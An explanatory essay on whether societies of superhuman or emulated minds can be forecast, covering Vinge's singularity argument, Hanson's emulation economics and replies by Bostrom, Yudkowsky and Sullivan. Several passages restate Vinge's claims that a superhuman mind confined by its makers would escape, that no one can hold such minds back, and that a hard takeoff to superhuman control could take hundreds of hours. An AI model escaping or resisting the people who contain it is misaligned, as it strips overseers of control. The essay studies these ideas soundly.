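# Whether societies of superhuman minds can be forecast

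## The question and its terms

Futurists, economists and philosophers have argued since the early 1990s over whether anyone can forecast a society of minds more intelligent than humans. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, gave the best-known negative answer in *Technological Singularity* (1993). He reported that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to keep their stories within known science, felt "an opaque wall across the future" because their most careful extrapolations soon led to minds they could not describe. Five years later, the economist Robin Hanson replied in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, a collection of comments he had invited and edited, that he saw no wall. He argued that our view of the future has always faded into a fog of possibilities, which new kinds of mind might thicken somewhat.

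Hanson and Vinge were partly talking about different things. Hanson's detailed forecasts concern copies of human minds, while Vinge's claim that the future is unknowable concerns minds that are better than human in kind. The word "unknowable" also covers several claims, some much stronger than others, and evidence against one may not count against the rest. A third group, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expects to predict superhuman minds from their goals and from physical limits.

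### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from a brain or built from scratch. An emulation is a digital mind made by scanning one human brain and running a model of it that behaves as the person would. Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) calls an emulation an "em" and defines it as a device that closely mimics the patterns of signals in a particular brain.

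This requires a great deal of computing power, a brain scan and a model of each type of cell. Hanson described the scan and the models in a talk on the book. The scan must be fine enough to show which cells, of what type, connect to what. Each model must capture how that type of cell takes signals in, changes its internal state and sends signals out. Together, the scan and the cell models give a model of the whole brain with the same input-output behaviour as the original. If it were connected to eyes, ears, a mouth and hands, it might talk and carry out requests much as the original would. Its last memory would be of being the human, so someone would have to convince it that it is the emulation.

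Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that the idea is to port the software in a human brain to new hardware. A programmer who emulates an old computer can run its programs without knowing how they work, as long as the emulator reproduces the machine. Similarly, the engineers would need a theory of brain cells but not a theory of thought. Hanson's definition concerns only signals, so it does not settle whether an em feels anything.

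An emulation society is an economy and culture in which emulations do most of the work.

Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind of human quality that runs much faster than ours. His example was a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than the jailers. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the jailers' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would find a way out after some years of such thought. He used "strong superhumanity" for a mind that is better in kind, not only faster. He admitted that it is hard to say precisely what this would be like, but he asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed and to consider whether a thousand years of a dog's experience would add up to any human insight.

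By these definitions, an emulation on fast hardware is only weakly superhuman until someone alters it. Vinge complained that many speculations about superintelligence rest on the weak model, and thought the best guesses about the later world would come from thinking about the strong one. Bostrom's term "superintelligence" can apply to either kind. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and leaves open how anyone might build it.

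### What people have meant by "singularity"

The word "singularity" is older than Vinge's use of it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Vinge thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intellect essential, and used the word to mean the arrival of minds greater than human, after which older models of the world fail.

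Vinge explained in his 1998 replies to Hanson's contributors that he had borrowed the word "singularity" from general relativity. He meant a point at which a simple model stops working and people need a more complicated one. In this sense, nothing has to become infinite, and forecasting past the singularity may still be possible if modellers can find the more complicated model.

Critics have nonetheless dismissed the idea as unphysical because they took the word in its strict mathematical sense. Anders Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses a simple equation that shows where the infinity comes from. Let knowledge X grow at the rate

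X′ = gX^φ

where g is a constant and φ measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up the discovery of more. With φ equal to 1, growth is exponential and X stays finite at every date. With φ above 1, X reaches infinity at a finite date. Take φ = 2, start X at 1 and let g be 0.02 a year. Knowledge doubles in 25 years, reaches ten times its starting level in year 45 and a hundred times in the middle of the fiftieth year, and at the end of that year the formula breaks down. Sandberg's view is that such a curve could describe growth accurately for a time and then cease to apply as other factors came in. Few people, if any, think that progress will really become infinite.

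Sandberg had earlier sorted the uses of the word "singularity" into three senses. The Australian writer Damien Broderick set them out in his contribution to the 1998 exchange, reprinted in *The Transhumanist Reader* (More and Vita-More, 2013). Transcension means that people turn into something completely different and unknowable, by augmentation or by "uploading", an older word for emulation. The inflexion point is the place on an S-shaped curve of progress where growth starts to slow. The prediction horizon is the point past which an observer can no longer usefully predict or understand events. By 2009 Sandberg had listed nine meanings, and he remarked that Vinge used several of them in his essay alone.

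These senses are largely unrelated. In the logistic equation that Sandberg gives for the S-shaped curve, knowledge, X, grows at the rate r(K − X)X, where r is a growth constant and K is the upper limit of what there is to know. Growth is fastest at the inflexion point, where X is half of K. Anyone who knew r and K could draw the rest of the curve, so an inflexion point involves no failure of prediction. A prediction horizon, however, depends on the observer. Alexander Chislenko, an AI theorist who also took part in the exchange, preferred the term "concept horizon" because it implies an observer. He thought most people had already reached that point.

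In his contribution to the exchange, Bostrom divides the subject into three claims. Verticality is the claim that technological development at some point becomes extremely fast. Superintelligence is the claim that someone creates superhuman artificial intelligence. Unpredictability is the claim that beyond some point we can predict nothing, except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics. Bostrom thought Vinge seemed to believe all three.

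Verticality and Superintelligence are claims about the world, whereas Unpredictability is a claim about what people can know of it, and it can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose that several rival groups build superhuman minds and that a century's worth of invention then takes a year. Bostrom expected independent competitors like these to act in some economically rational ways. If an observer correctly predicted even one of these ways of acting, such as moving work to wherever power was cheapest, the prediction could not have been derived from physics alone. The claim that we can predict nothing would then be false, even though development was extremely fast and the minds were superhuman.

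Bostrom suspected that instead of several competitors there might be a singleton, his term for a world in which one agent or body makes the decisions at the highest level. He thought some prediction was possible even then, for instance that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The speed limit in that forecast comes from physics, but the claim that the superintelligence would want to spread depends on a view about its goals. If Unpredictability did fail in this way, one could say either that no singularity had happened or that one had happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature, and Bostrom considered this purely a choice of words.

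### Four things "unknowable" can mean

Vinge described science-fiction writers who could not write a convincing story about the world after superhuman minds appear, because a novelist has to supply what the characters want and how they reason. This claim about novelists is doubtful. Broderick (2012) observes that the prospect rarely stops science-fiction writers, who can at least describe the period leading up to it. Vinge himself designed a fictional universe to explore different possibilities for superhuman minds. But a story can be vivid and wrong, so whether such fiction exists matters little to a forecaster.

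Another objection is that no one can imagine living in such a world. Bostrom agrees, but says this does not stop unaugmented humans from usefully predicting much of how its inhabitants would behave. If later beings rearranged the universe to contain as much pleasure as possible, he notes, we might know they had done so and still have no idea what their experiences felt like. Demographers do something similar when they project the population of a country whose daily life they could not describe.

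"Unknowable" may also mean that nobody can predict what the inhabitants will choose. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, an explainer from a transhumanist think tank, accepts that superintelligent beings will have ideas and intentions we cannot now conceive, but says we can still expect profound changes. It gives the analogy of a nuclear bomb wired to a random trigger, where we can predict the scale of the damage even though we cannot predict when the bomb will go off.

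The broadest meaning is that nothing about the structure of the society can be known in advance, including whether it has wages, a growing population or more than one member. The reasoning, as given in *Will Technology Help Us Transcend the Human Condition?*, an essay in The Philosophers' Magazine, is that prediction relies on some fixed parameters and the world after a singularity is supposed to share none with ours, so that future is "a perfect blank". Bostrom's Unpredictability is nearly the same claim, with an exception for physics. Of the four meanings, only the broadest would rule out a social science of superhuman minds. The other three would not, because an actuary could still estimate the death rate of a society that novelists could not portray, whose members' experience we could not imagine and whose members' decisions surprised every observer.

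Vinge was drawn to more than one of these positions. In his 1998 replies he called it "very credible" that progress in a superhuman world would be qualitatively different from past progress and less knowable. This is the mild form of his claim, and much of it is compatible with Hanson's fog. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong form, that superhumans would be unknowable, though he said he found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible.

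### Structural and conditional forecasts

A structural forecast is a prediction about the pattern of a society, such as its wages or population, that leaves open what any member will think or do. An example is "wages in an emulation society will stay close to the cost of running an emulation". Life insurers depend on such forecasts when they estimate how many of their customers will die in a year without knowing which ones. Klein's *Q&A with Robin Hanson* lists the features that Hanson tries to forecast, including wage competition, city sizes, growth rates, governance, law and war. Mating and conversation habits are also on the list, but they are less purely structural because they depend a good deal on what individuals are like, so forecasting them requires more assumptions about the minds involved.

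A conditional forecast is a prediction of what follows if a stated assumption holds, with no claim that it will hold. Sandberg's paper predicts that extremely rapid economic growth becomes likely if minds become copyable. This forecast is also structural, but a conditional forecast need not be. For example, "If you offer this emulation the job, she will take it" is conditional but not structural, because it concerns a single person's choice.

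*The Age of Em* is a book-length conditional forecast. Its stated method is to assume that emulations are cheap to make, apply standard, consensus science repeatedly, and fill in further details with whatever values are most likely or simplest to analyse. For example, it usually assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated. These extra assumptions are also part of the forecast's condition. The book's reasoning would be unaffected if nobody ever built an emulation, but very high wages in a world with cheap emulations and competitive markets would be strong evidence against it. Horgan asked Hanson whether the book was a prediction or a thought experiment, and a conditional forecast has something of both. It predicts what would follow from an assumption, but the likelihood of that assumption needs separate evidence. Sandberg similarly argues that formal models force modellers to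 show their assumptions, and that seeing how the results change with those assumptions may matter more than the predictions.

### The main texts

The written record starts with Vinge's 1966 story "Bookworm, Run!", about a chimpanzee with artificially enhanced intelligence. In a short column in the magazine *Omni* in 1983, he used the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman minds. He presented the full essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, in March 1993 at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center, and *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter. Hanson's first long treatment of emulations, "If Uploads Come First", appeared in the magazine *Extropy* in 1994. In 1998 he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on an email list in September. Hanson's book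 on an emulation society, *The Age of Em*, came out in 2016.

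## Vinge's case that superhuman minds close off the future

Vernor Vinge's claim that superhuman minds close off the future began with a story he could not sell. He ran into the problem of such minds as a teenage writer, two decades before he used the word "singularity". He later became a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University and held the post until 2000, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*.

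### The story Campbell refused

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, in his last year of high school, according to *A Tribute to Vernor Vinge* (2024), a blog obituary. The magazine *Analog* printed it in March 1966. The hero is a chimpanzee whom experimenters have raised to human intelligence with the help of a computer link. A human author can write this character because a human could think anything the chimpanzee thinks, but a person with the same link would be much harder to write.

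*Vinge's Road to the Singularity* (2012), a blog essay on his fiction, recounts that Vinge first planned a story about a human with computer-enhanced intelligence, until his younger sister talked him into writing about the chimpanzee instead. When he later tried to publish the story about the human, John W. Campbell, the editor of *Analog*, rejected it with the note "You can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Some readers quote the note with "tell" in place of "write", and some describe the rejected work as a sequel to "Bookworm, Run!", but in both versions Campbell objected to the subject rather than to Vinge's skill.

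According to the blog essay, Campbell's point is that human beings lack the intellectual tools to understand someone of superhuman intelligence. The essay adds the inference that we could not understand a society of such people either. Campbell's note, as quoted, concerns only one character in one story, and much of the later dispute is about whether the inference to a whole society is sound.

Before Vinge gave up on enhanced minds, he wrote about characters with enhanced intelligence who conquer their worlds or threaten to, in his first novel, *Grimm's World* (1969), and his novella "True Names". Readers can follow these characters, however clever they are, because wanting to rule the world is a familiar motive. By the early 1980s, Vinge had come to think that such minds would have unfamiliar motives.

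### The black hole

In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge recalled telling the audience of a panel at a 1982 artificial intelligence conference that whatever followed superhuman intelligence would be "fundamentally unintelligible". He granted that past inventions had also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they arrived. If a time machine brought Mark Twain to the twenty-first century, Vinge said, someone could explain our world to him in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish.

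Vinge's test here is whether someone could explain the new world to us, which is different from whether we could have foreseen it. Twain could not have forecast the internet, although he would have understood it. People can also predict things they don't understand. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses from records of past ones without any correct idea of what the moon was. A society we could not understand could likewise have features we could predict. However, the Babylonians had centuries of eclipse records, and nobody has a record of superhuman societies.

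Vinge put the idea into print in a January 1983 *Omni* column, which he calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the central passage, reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity*, Vinge wrote that we will soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that human history will then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He thought the prospect already haunted some science-fiction writers. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed a nuclear war in between to hold back progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

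In this passage the writer's difficulty has become a claim about history. Vinge gave his reason for the change in a 2001 remark to the magazine *Locus*, also quoted in the dictionary. He said the creative impetus would no longer come from us, so what it produced would be "in some sense unknowable". This explains why human inventors would lose track of the inventions, but it does not by itself show that every feature of the later world would be hidden from them.

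Vinge's comparison to a black hole does not rule out all knowledge of the future. He told Lightspeed that in general relativity one can get only a few types of information out of a black hole, and that he had in mind a social or technological version of this. In the standard theory, an outside observer can still measure a black hole's mass, electric charge and spin. If the comparison holds, observers on our side of the event could know a few general facts about the society beyond it but none of the detail, though Vinge did not say what those facts would be.

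Vinge dramatised the idea in *Marooned in Realtime* (1986). The characters travel into the future inside "bobbles", fields that stop time for whoever is within. They come out some time after 2250 to find Earth's cities empty and in ruins. Two of them suspect that humanity became ultra-intelligent and left. According to the blog essay, Vinge favoured this explanation, though he never confirms it in the book. The essay also notes that in the early twenty-third century one group of slightly enhanced humans learns to distil antimatter from the sun, and that only two years later another group, slightly more enhanced, finds the project boring. An observer who understood the engineering could still have failed to predict that people able to do it would lose interest.

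### The 1993 argument

Vinge made his fullest case in an essay he presented in 1993. He did not set it out formally, and some parts of it appear pages away from the conclusion they support. Put in order, the argument is roughly as follows.

1. Technology will soon produce minds greater than human. Computers might wake up, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman, or biologists might improve the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.
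2. These minds will speed up progress, and some of that progress will consist of still greater minds. I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work would design better machines. Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Natural selection tries out a change by letting animals live or die, while humans can run through a what-if in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave us behind as we left the animals behind.
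3. Nobody can hold the process back. A government that forbids such work hands the advantage to its rivals. A mind locked in a building would find its way out, and rules strict enough to bind it would make it less able than its unbound competitors.
4. The minds to think about are better in kind, and not only faster. A dog's mind at very high speed would still be a dog's mind.
5. Strongly superhuman minds will not have fixed boundaries. They will communicate at variable bandwidths, some far higher than speech or writing allows. Pieces of one ego may be copied and merged with others, and self-awareness may grow or shrink to fit the problem in hand.
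6. Our ideas about people assume fixed boundaries. Vinge's example is morality. He thought the new era too different for "the classical frame of good and evil", which rests on isolated, unchanging minds joined by narrow channels.
7. We must therefore discard our old models.

The first three steps concern whether the minds arrive and how quickly, and Bostrom rightly separated those questions from what anyone can predict. Speed does affect how much people can prepare. In notes added in 2003, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or more than a century. He thought a soft takeoff would be much more open to planning and experiment.

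Vinge's argument depends mostly on its later steps, and the dog example supports it less than it first appears to. If extra speed does not turn one kind of mind into another, what psychologists know about people should mostly apply to a fast emulation. Vinge accepted much of this in the email discussion among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). He wrote that the most conservative form of uploading gives only weak superhumanity, and that even immortality would not take the participants beyond "the compass of the original blueprint". His case for unknowability requires minds that differ from ours in kind. The dog example helps readers imagine such a difference, but it is not evidence that a comparable gap exists between us and some higher kind of mind.

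The claim about boundaries should worry a forecaster more. If two lawyers merged into a single mind for an afternoon to work on a case, and that mind then split into three, it would be unclear who had earned the fee or whom the client should sue over bad advice. The problem goes beyond writing novels about such a society, because wages, populations, contracts and votes all depend on being able to say where one person stops and the next begins.

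The same example suggests why Vinge connected boundaries with morality. Theft requires an owner and a thief who stay distinct, and a promise requires someone who will still be around to keep it. Vinge thought that certain notions of ethics would still apply. Although his essay is famous for the claim that no one can guess the structure of a strongly superhuman society, he guessed at part of it, suggesting that there might be rules for telling self from other by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Under such rules, two processes that share all their thoughts would count as one self, and two that only exchange messages would count as two.

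A friend of Vinge's in robotics had a different objection. He said the later world would be perfectly intelligible to anyone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed in the Lightspeed interview that people who amplified their own minds would understand what was going on, but he doubted that this made the change ordinary from our point of view. In the email discussion he compared it to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. The child could be called an enhanced embryo, but the change is so large that the description seems wrong. The friend's objection does not help much with forecasting in any case, because a forecast has to be made before the forecaster's mind is amplified.

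### From one mind to a society

Campbell's rule is weaker than it sounds, even for authors. A novelist can portray someone quicker and better informed than she is by spending a month on a reply that the character makes in a second, asking experts for help, or deciding who committed the murder before writing how the detective works it out. These methods work quite well for weak superhumanity, where the character has thoughts that a human could reach with more time. They fail for a character whose best ideas no human would reach, so the rule is plausible for strong superhumanity.

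Even there, the rule limits only what an author can write. An actuary needs to know much less than a novelist, and relies mainly on total deaths following much the same pattern this year as last year. Campbell's rule shows that nobody can forecast the society only if one also assumes that such regularities would disappear when the minds changed. They might, but the writer's difficulty is no reason to think so.

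Damien Sullivan drew the same distinction in the email discussion in September 1998. He wrote that if a singularity is just the point where science-fiction writers can no longer imagine stories, then "the dissolution of human beings into an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" would qualify. An economist watching it might see only a modest rise in gross national product.

Sullivan argued that much of what people expected from merged minds had already happened in markets. Companies in Silicon Valley form, dissolve and recombine. The American economy reorganised itself for war in the 1940s and later built a huge structure to send people to the moon, and each time the pieces went back to other work. No one person fully understands a Boeing 747. He wrote that direct links between brains would be revolutionary for individuals and might make organisations more efficient, but that the type of process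 above the level of the individual would be the same as in the West today.

This is a good reply to the claim that fluid boundaries alone defeat social science, since economists already study firms that merge and split. But when a firm dissolves, its workers and shareholders still exist and still want things, and much of economics depends on that. It is unclear whether anything with wants of its own would persist in Sullivan's soup. His measure, gross national product (GNP), also poses a difficulty because it mostly counts what people sell and leaves out the cooking and cleaning they do for their own families. If merged minds shared their thoughts instead of selling them to one another, GNP could fall even as they did far more work. So the economist in the example might well see something modest, but only because GNP had stopped recording the change.

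### Yudkowsky's stronger version

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who contributed to the 1998 exchange, questioned the regularities themselves. He thought that people who ask how the singularity will change our world carry over assumptions they have not noticed. Those assumptions come from norms we have observed, which he traced back through long chains of causes to evolution, the large-scale laws of physics and "mortal game theory". Game theory is the study of how agents choose when the result for each depends on what the others do. He believed none of these foundations would survive. He judged any claim about life after the singularity by whether its author could program the argument into an AI that began as a blank slate.

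Evolution sometimes does better than an intelligent designer, but he thought it never does better than a superintelligent one, so superior force would annul whatever natural selection had imposed. He also argued that ordinary physics wastes computing power on a vast scale. A basketball in flight uses septillions of particles that could be computing, just to work out one simple integral. A superintelligence could replace the ball with a simulation and keep the spare capacity. On game theory, he only asked whether there would be conflicting goals, limited resources, or more than one distinguishable agent.

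These questions raise a broader problem than Campbell's note or Vinge's goldfish. A forecast that wages will stay low because many workers compete for the same jobs assumes that there are many workers, that they want something an employer has, and that it is scarce. If a single mind ran everything and lacked nothing, there would be no wages to forecast, however well the forecaster understood minds.

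But Yudkowsky's argument about physics is hard to reconcile with his question about resources. A superintelligence has no reason to turn a basketball into spare computing capacity unless it wants more capacity than it has, and in that case its resources are limited. He also wrote as if the Earth and the sun might soon become computing elements, which suggests a mind that wants a great deal of matter. His picture of the future therefore seems to include scarcity.

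If scarcity remains, some economic reasoning still applies, even to a single agent. Suppose one mind has 100 units of energy to divide between two tasks, and that x units spent on the first yield 2√x while y units spent on the second yield √y. The total yield is greatest when one more unit would add the same amount in either task, which happens at 80 units for the first and 20 for the second. The calculation requires no market, wage or rival. An observer who knew the mind's goal and the returns it faced could predict the split.

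The observer would need to know the goal, though. Yudkowsky's answer to what life would be like afterwards was "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question. But he also predicted that the new minds would be better than us at working out the ultimate good and more likely to act on it. This is a forecast about motives, which Vinge had come to regard as the least predictable thing about superhuman minds. Yudkowsky's comment is useful as a list of conditions for social science to work, though it does not establish that social science would fail. Someone who forecasts the economy of superhuman minds needs to argue that there will be several of them, that they will want different things and that they will not have enough of everything.

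### How Vinge wrote around the wall

Vinge kept setting novels in the far future. In his 2003 notes he remarked that science-fiction writers had a "bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines were possible, or for keeping them away from the plot. Each of his own tricks changes a particular assumption in his argument and shows what he thought would follow.

The nuclear war in the *Omni* column is the crudest. It delays the minds, and Vinge supposed that a writer could then extrapolate past a century in the old way. In *A Deepness in the Sky* he made superhuman machines impossible instead. He told Salon (1999) that the novel takes place in a universe where nobody can solve very large software problems. He took this possibility seriously outside fiction, and came to regard it as the strongest argument against a singularity. In the 2003 notes he offered a half-joking law that the best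 possible effectiveness of software, E, grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware, H:

E = k log H

where k is a constant. Under this law, hardware that improves from a million units to a million million only doubles what the software can do. Engineers could go on building faster machines for centuries and never get a mind out of them.

In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, the notes for a talk on long-term thinking, Vinge (2007) wrote that events after the singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". He added that this makes long-term thinking impractical, almost by definition, in a future that contains a singularity, so the talk considered futures without one. As he had with novelists, Vinge inferred that planners cannot plan for these events because they cannot imagine them, but he gave no argument for that step.

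Other stories keep the superhuman minds but are told from an outside viewpoint. The SF Encyclopedia notes how often writers show such changes through outsiders, among them Vinge's chimpanzee and the people immune to the biological transformation in Greg Bear's *Blood Music*. Charles Stross came closer in *Accelerando* (2005), which follows events from about the 2010s to the 2070s. Vinge called it probably the most courageous attempt, and recalled Stross saying that by the last decades he no longer seriously claimed the real thing would be like that. The characters of *Marooned in Realtime* miss the event. When they emerge, they can see that Earth's population has dropped to nothing, but they have to guess at the cause.

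*A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992) has the most elaborate arrangement, a galaxy divided into zones with different physical limits. Superhuman intelligence is possible only in some regions. In a neighbouring zone it is impossible, but ships can travel faster than light. In another, neither is possible, and in the Unthinking Depths not even human-level intelligence can exist. Vinge called this a "magical assumption" and said it let him have in one universe what he could otherwise have shown only over time, as technology improved. Characters who fly outward through the zones reach conditions that would otherwise come later in history.

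Sullivan noticed that these zones have an economy. Civilisations in the High Beyond, a region near the top, make devices that those lower down cannot produce even when they understand them. They sell these devices for raw materials and art. Sullivan compared this to trade between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, though the Western advantage comes from better organisation and not from the physics of the novel's zones. The trade in the novel is easy to follow, even though the buyers could never build what they buy. But Sullivan also pointed out that the inhabitants of the High Beyond are much like those below, only better organised and probably better educated. Vinge could therefore describe the trade in familiar terms while writing about roughly human minds.

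## Hanson's case that standard economics can describe an emulation society

Robin Hanson, like Vinge in his novels, limits himself to roughly human minds, but he does so to make forecasts. He supposes that engineers learn to copy human minds before anyone learns to design better ones, and works out what economics and other established sciences imply about the society that follows.

### The method

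In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) began by granting much of what sceptics say about forecasting. He wrote that nobody can say with confidence what space travel would mean for an ordinary person, because so much else may change before people colonise space. He thought emulation was an exception, "more like a crack of dawn than a fog", because its main effects would be much the same whatever happened in the years before it. If so, a forecaster can predict those effects without first predicting the intervening decades.

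Engineers could emulate a brain without a theory of how it thinks, and Hanson assumes they will still lack one when they first do so. This assumption lets him hold human psychology fixed, because people who do not know how a brain is organised can do little to redesign it. Emulations would therefore keep roughly the motives and abilities of the people they were copied from. *The Age of Em* allows for some tweaks, and for investors who choose unusual people to copy, but it treats the emulated mind as human throughout. Several reviewers denied that emulated minds would stay human.

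Hanson also assumes that emulations arrive before human-level artificial intelligence built from scratch. In *Future Influence Is Hard*, a blog post, he describes the book's predictions as conditional on emulations being the first machines able to replace almost all human labour. He defended this order in a talk on *The Age of Em*, citing his conversations with AI researchers who had at least twenty years in the field. When he asked how far the field had come in that time, they typically answered 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities. At that rate, reaching human abilities would take two to four centuries in total. Those answers predate today's language models, and the pace they imply now looks much too slow. Emulations are therefore less likely to come first, but this does not undermine Hanson's predictions about what would happen if they did.

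With these assumptions, Hanson applies accepted results from one field after another. He defended this approach to Horgan by saying that "we can in fact study the future by just consistently applying standard theories". When nobody knows which technologies will arrive, he said, analysts can apply theory to a scenario for each, and betting markets can estimate which are likely and when. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he conceded that social theories are less accurate and less testable than physical ones, but said economists often have useful things to say about unprecedented situations.

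The book's full scenario combines many guesses, so it is much less likely than any one of them. If it consisted of twenty independent guesses, each 80 per cent likely to be right, about sixteen would be right on average, but the chance of all twenty being right would be about 1 per cent. The guesses are actually linked, so many would fail together if copying emulations turned out to be expensive, for example. It makes more sense to ask what each forecast depends on than to accept or reject the whole scenario.

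### How copying sets the wage

Hanson's most important result concerns wages. In 1994 he gave the example of an emulated contract lawyer who does not care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, who would start with no possessions, spouse or job. The lawyer might agree if she thought the copy's life would be worth living. The copy would already have the lawyer's training, so she could earn a lawyer's wage from her first day. If that wage were high enough, the copy could borrow the price of her own hardware and repay it from her earnings.

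A lawyer who reasons this way will keep agreeing to be copied until wages fall to the lowest level she would accept for her copies. Even if most lawyers refuse, a few who agree are enough to push wages that low, because each can become millions of workers. Hanson concluded that a large fraction of all contract lawyers would then be copies of one person.

In a simplified version of the argument, the wage settles at the cost of running an emulation. Suppose that this cost is c dollars a year, that making a copy costs nothing more, and that copies will work for any wage that covers c. If the wage is above c, whoever adds another copy gains the difference, so people add copies, and the wage falls as employers put the new workers to less and less valuable tasks. If the wage is below c, some copies cannot pay for their hardware and stop running, and the wage rises again.

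The number of workers depends on something else, the demand for labour. Economists often write this as

L = L₀(w/w₀)^(−e)

where L₀ is the number of people employed at a starting wage w₀. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly hiring responds to the wage. With e equal to 1, halving the wage doubles the number of workers, and with e equal to 2 it quadruples the number.

In this illustrative example, a billion workers each earn $50,000 a year at the start, and an emulation costs $500 a year to run. The wage falls to a hundredth of its old level. If emulations do all the work, the results are as follows.

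| Elasticity e | Yearly wage | Workers | Total wages a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500 | 10 billion | $5 trillion |
| 1 | $500 | 100 billion | $50 trillion |
| 2 | $500 | 10 trillion | $5,000 trillion |

The wage is the same in every row, so an economist could forecast it from the running cost alone. The population varies by a factor of a thousand, and total wages, which started at $50 trillion, could fall to a tenth of that, stay the same or grow a hundredfold. Nobody has measured e for a hundredfold fall in wages, and estimates from present labour markets are a poor guide because wages there usually move by a few per cent. Some structural forecasts therefore require far less knowledge than others, even when they come from the same model.

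Forecasting wages also requires little information about law. According to IEEE Spectrum, cheap machine workers might, for example, be slaves, illegal residents, debtors or free minds who rent their bodies. Hanson's conclusions do not depend much on which of these is most common. He thinks slavery would be possible, but that an owner would make little profit from a slave who earned barely more than she cost to run.

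Hanson's colleague Bryan Caplan, an economist, objected on Econlib (2016) that there is no simple standard theory of which people would be emulated, and that the analysis cannot begin without one. The derivation of the wage doesn't need such a theory, since it only requires that some of the people copied be capable and willing to work for low wages. Caplan's objection applies more strongly to the book's forecasts about religion, personality or manners, which depend on who those people are.

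*The Age of Em* puts the actual wage a little above the minimum. It predicts that almost all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities once a thousand scanned humans compete for jobs and engineers have found a thousand useful ways to tweak a mind. With the figures above, wages could be up to $2,000. A 2016 review of the book on the blog Bayesian Investor raised the question of whether wages would be 50 per cent or 1 per cent above subsistence, and interpreted Hanson as hinting at 50. A higher wage would reduce the population more than proportionally. At an elasticity of 2, a wage of $2,000 instead of $500 would mean 625 billion workers instead of 10 trillion.

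Economists call such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, who argued that population grows until income covers little more than necessities. Hanson points out that most humans before industry, and almost all animals ever, lived at this level. An emulation earning such wages would have little left over after paying for its hardware, but it could live without the hunger and disease that the word suggests.

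### What would break the wage result

The result depends most on free copying. Suppose a government allows only 10 billion workers to exist. Rearranging the demand equation gives a wage of w₀(L/L₀)^(−1/e), which is $500 at an elasticity of 0.5, $5,000 at 1 and about $15,800 at 2. With a cap, the forecaster has to know the elasticity as well as the politics that produced the cap.

Hanson doubts that such a cap would last. In 1994 he argued that if one country banned emulation, another would develop it, and that even a world government might miss copying that people hid with cryptography. According to IEEE Spectrum, the wealth available from cheap workers would quickly create a black market unless enforcement was global and draconian. Hanson accepts that strong worldwide coordination could limit copying, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. Bostrom's singleton might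 well manage it. The wage forecast therefore depends partly on a forecast of world politics, where economics is less helpful.

Copies could also restrict their own numbers to raise their wages. Hanson's argument requires enough willing copiers that they "can't effectively conspire to keep their wages high", as he put it in a footnote. If a single "clan" (the term in *The Age of Em* for all the copies of one person) supplied every worker in the example and demand had an elasticity of 2, the clan would maximize its profit by running 2.5 trillion copies at a wage of $1,000, twice the running cost. At an elasticity of 1 or less, it could keep increasing its profit by raising the wage, as long as the elasticity didn't change.

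A cartel of many clans is harder to maintain because each can win more work by undercutting the others, so Hanson's figure of a thousand scanned humans matters. Soon after the first few scans, a handful of clans might well control a profession. He expected some clans to limit copying to recover the cost of training, much as software companies charge far more for a copy than it costs to make.

The calculation also assumes, less obviously, that c stays at $500 however many emulations there are. Ten trillion of them would need a great deal of hardware, power and cooling. If any of these ran short, its price would rise. The wage would still equal the running cost, but the running cost would now depend on the size of the population, and therefore on e. Better technology would lower the running cost, and Hanson expects computing to keep getting cheaper.

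Finally, people might refuse to be copied at such wages. Hanson agreed that few productive people today would work at subsistence level, so the population explosion would end early if values stayed fixed. But he argued from evolutionary theory that values would shift, because copies share the original's values and those who accept low wages make more copies. Investors would speed this up by seeking out capable people with unusual values and lending to them first. Hanson thought selection would favour lineages that earned the best long-run return rather than the poorest possible ones, so emulations would give up frills but keep any spending that made them more productive.

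This is a good argument as long as people differ in how little they are willing to live on, and some of the most willing are also good at their jobs. The wage forecast then depends on a minority of volunteers, which is easier to believe in than a general change in human preferences.

### Workers as a form of capital

Factories can make more machines but not more workers, who take about twenty years to raise and train. As machines accumulate, each new one therefore adds less to output. An emulation is a worker that a factory can make, and Hanson's growth forecast follows from this.

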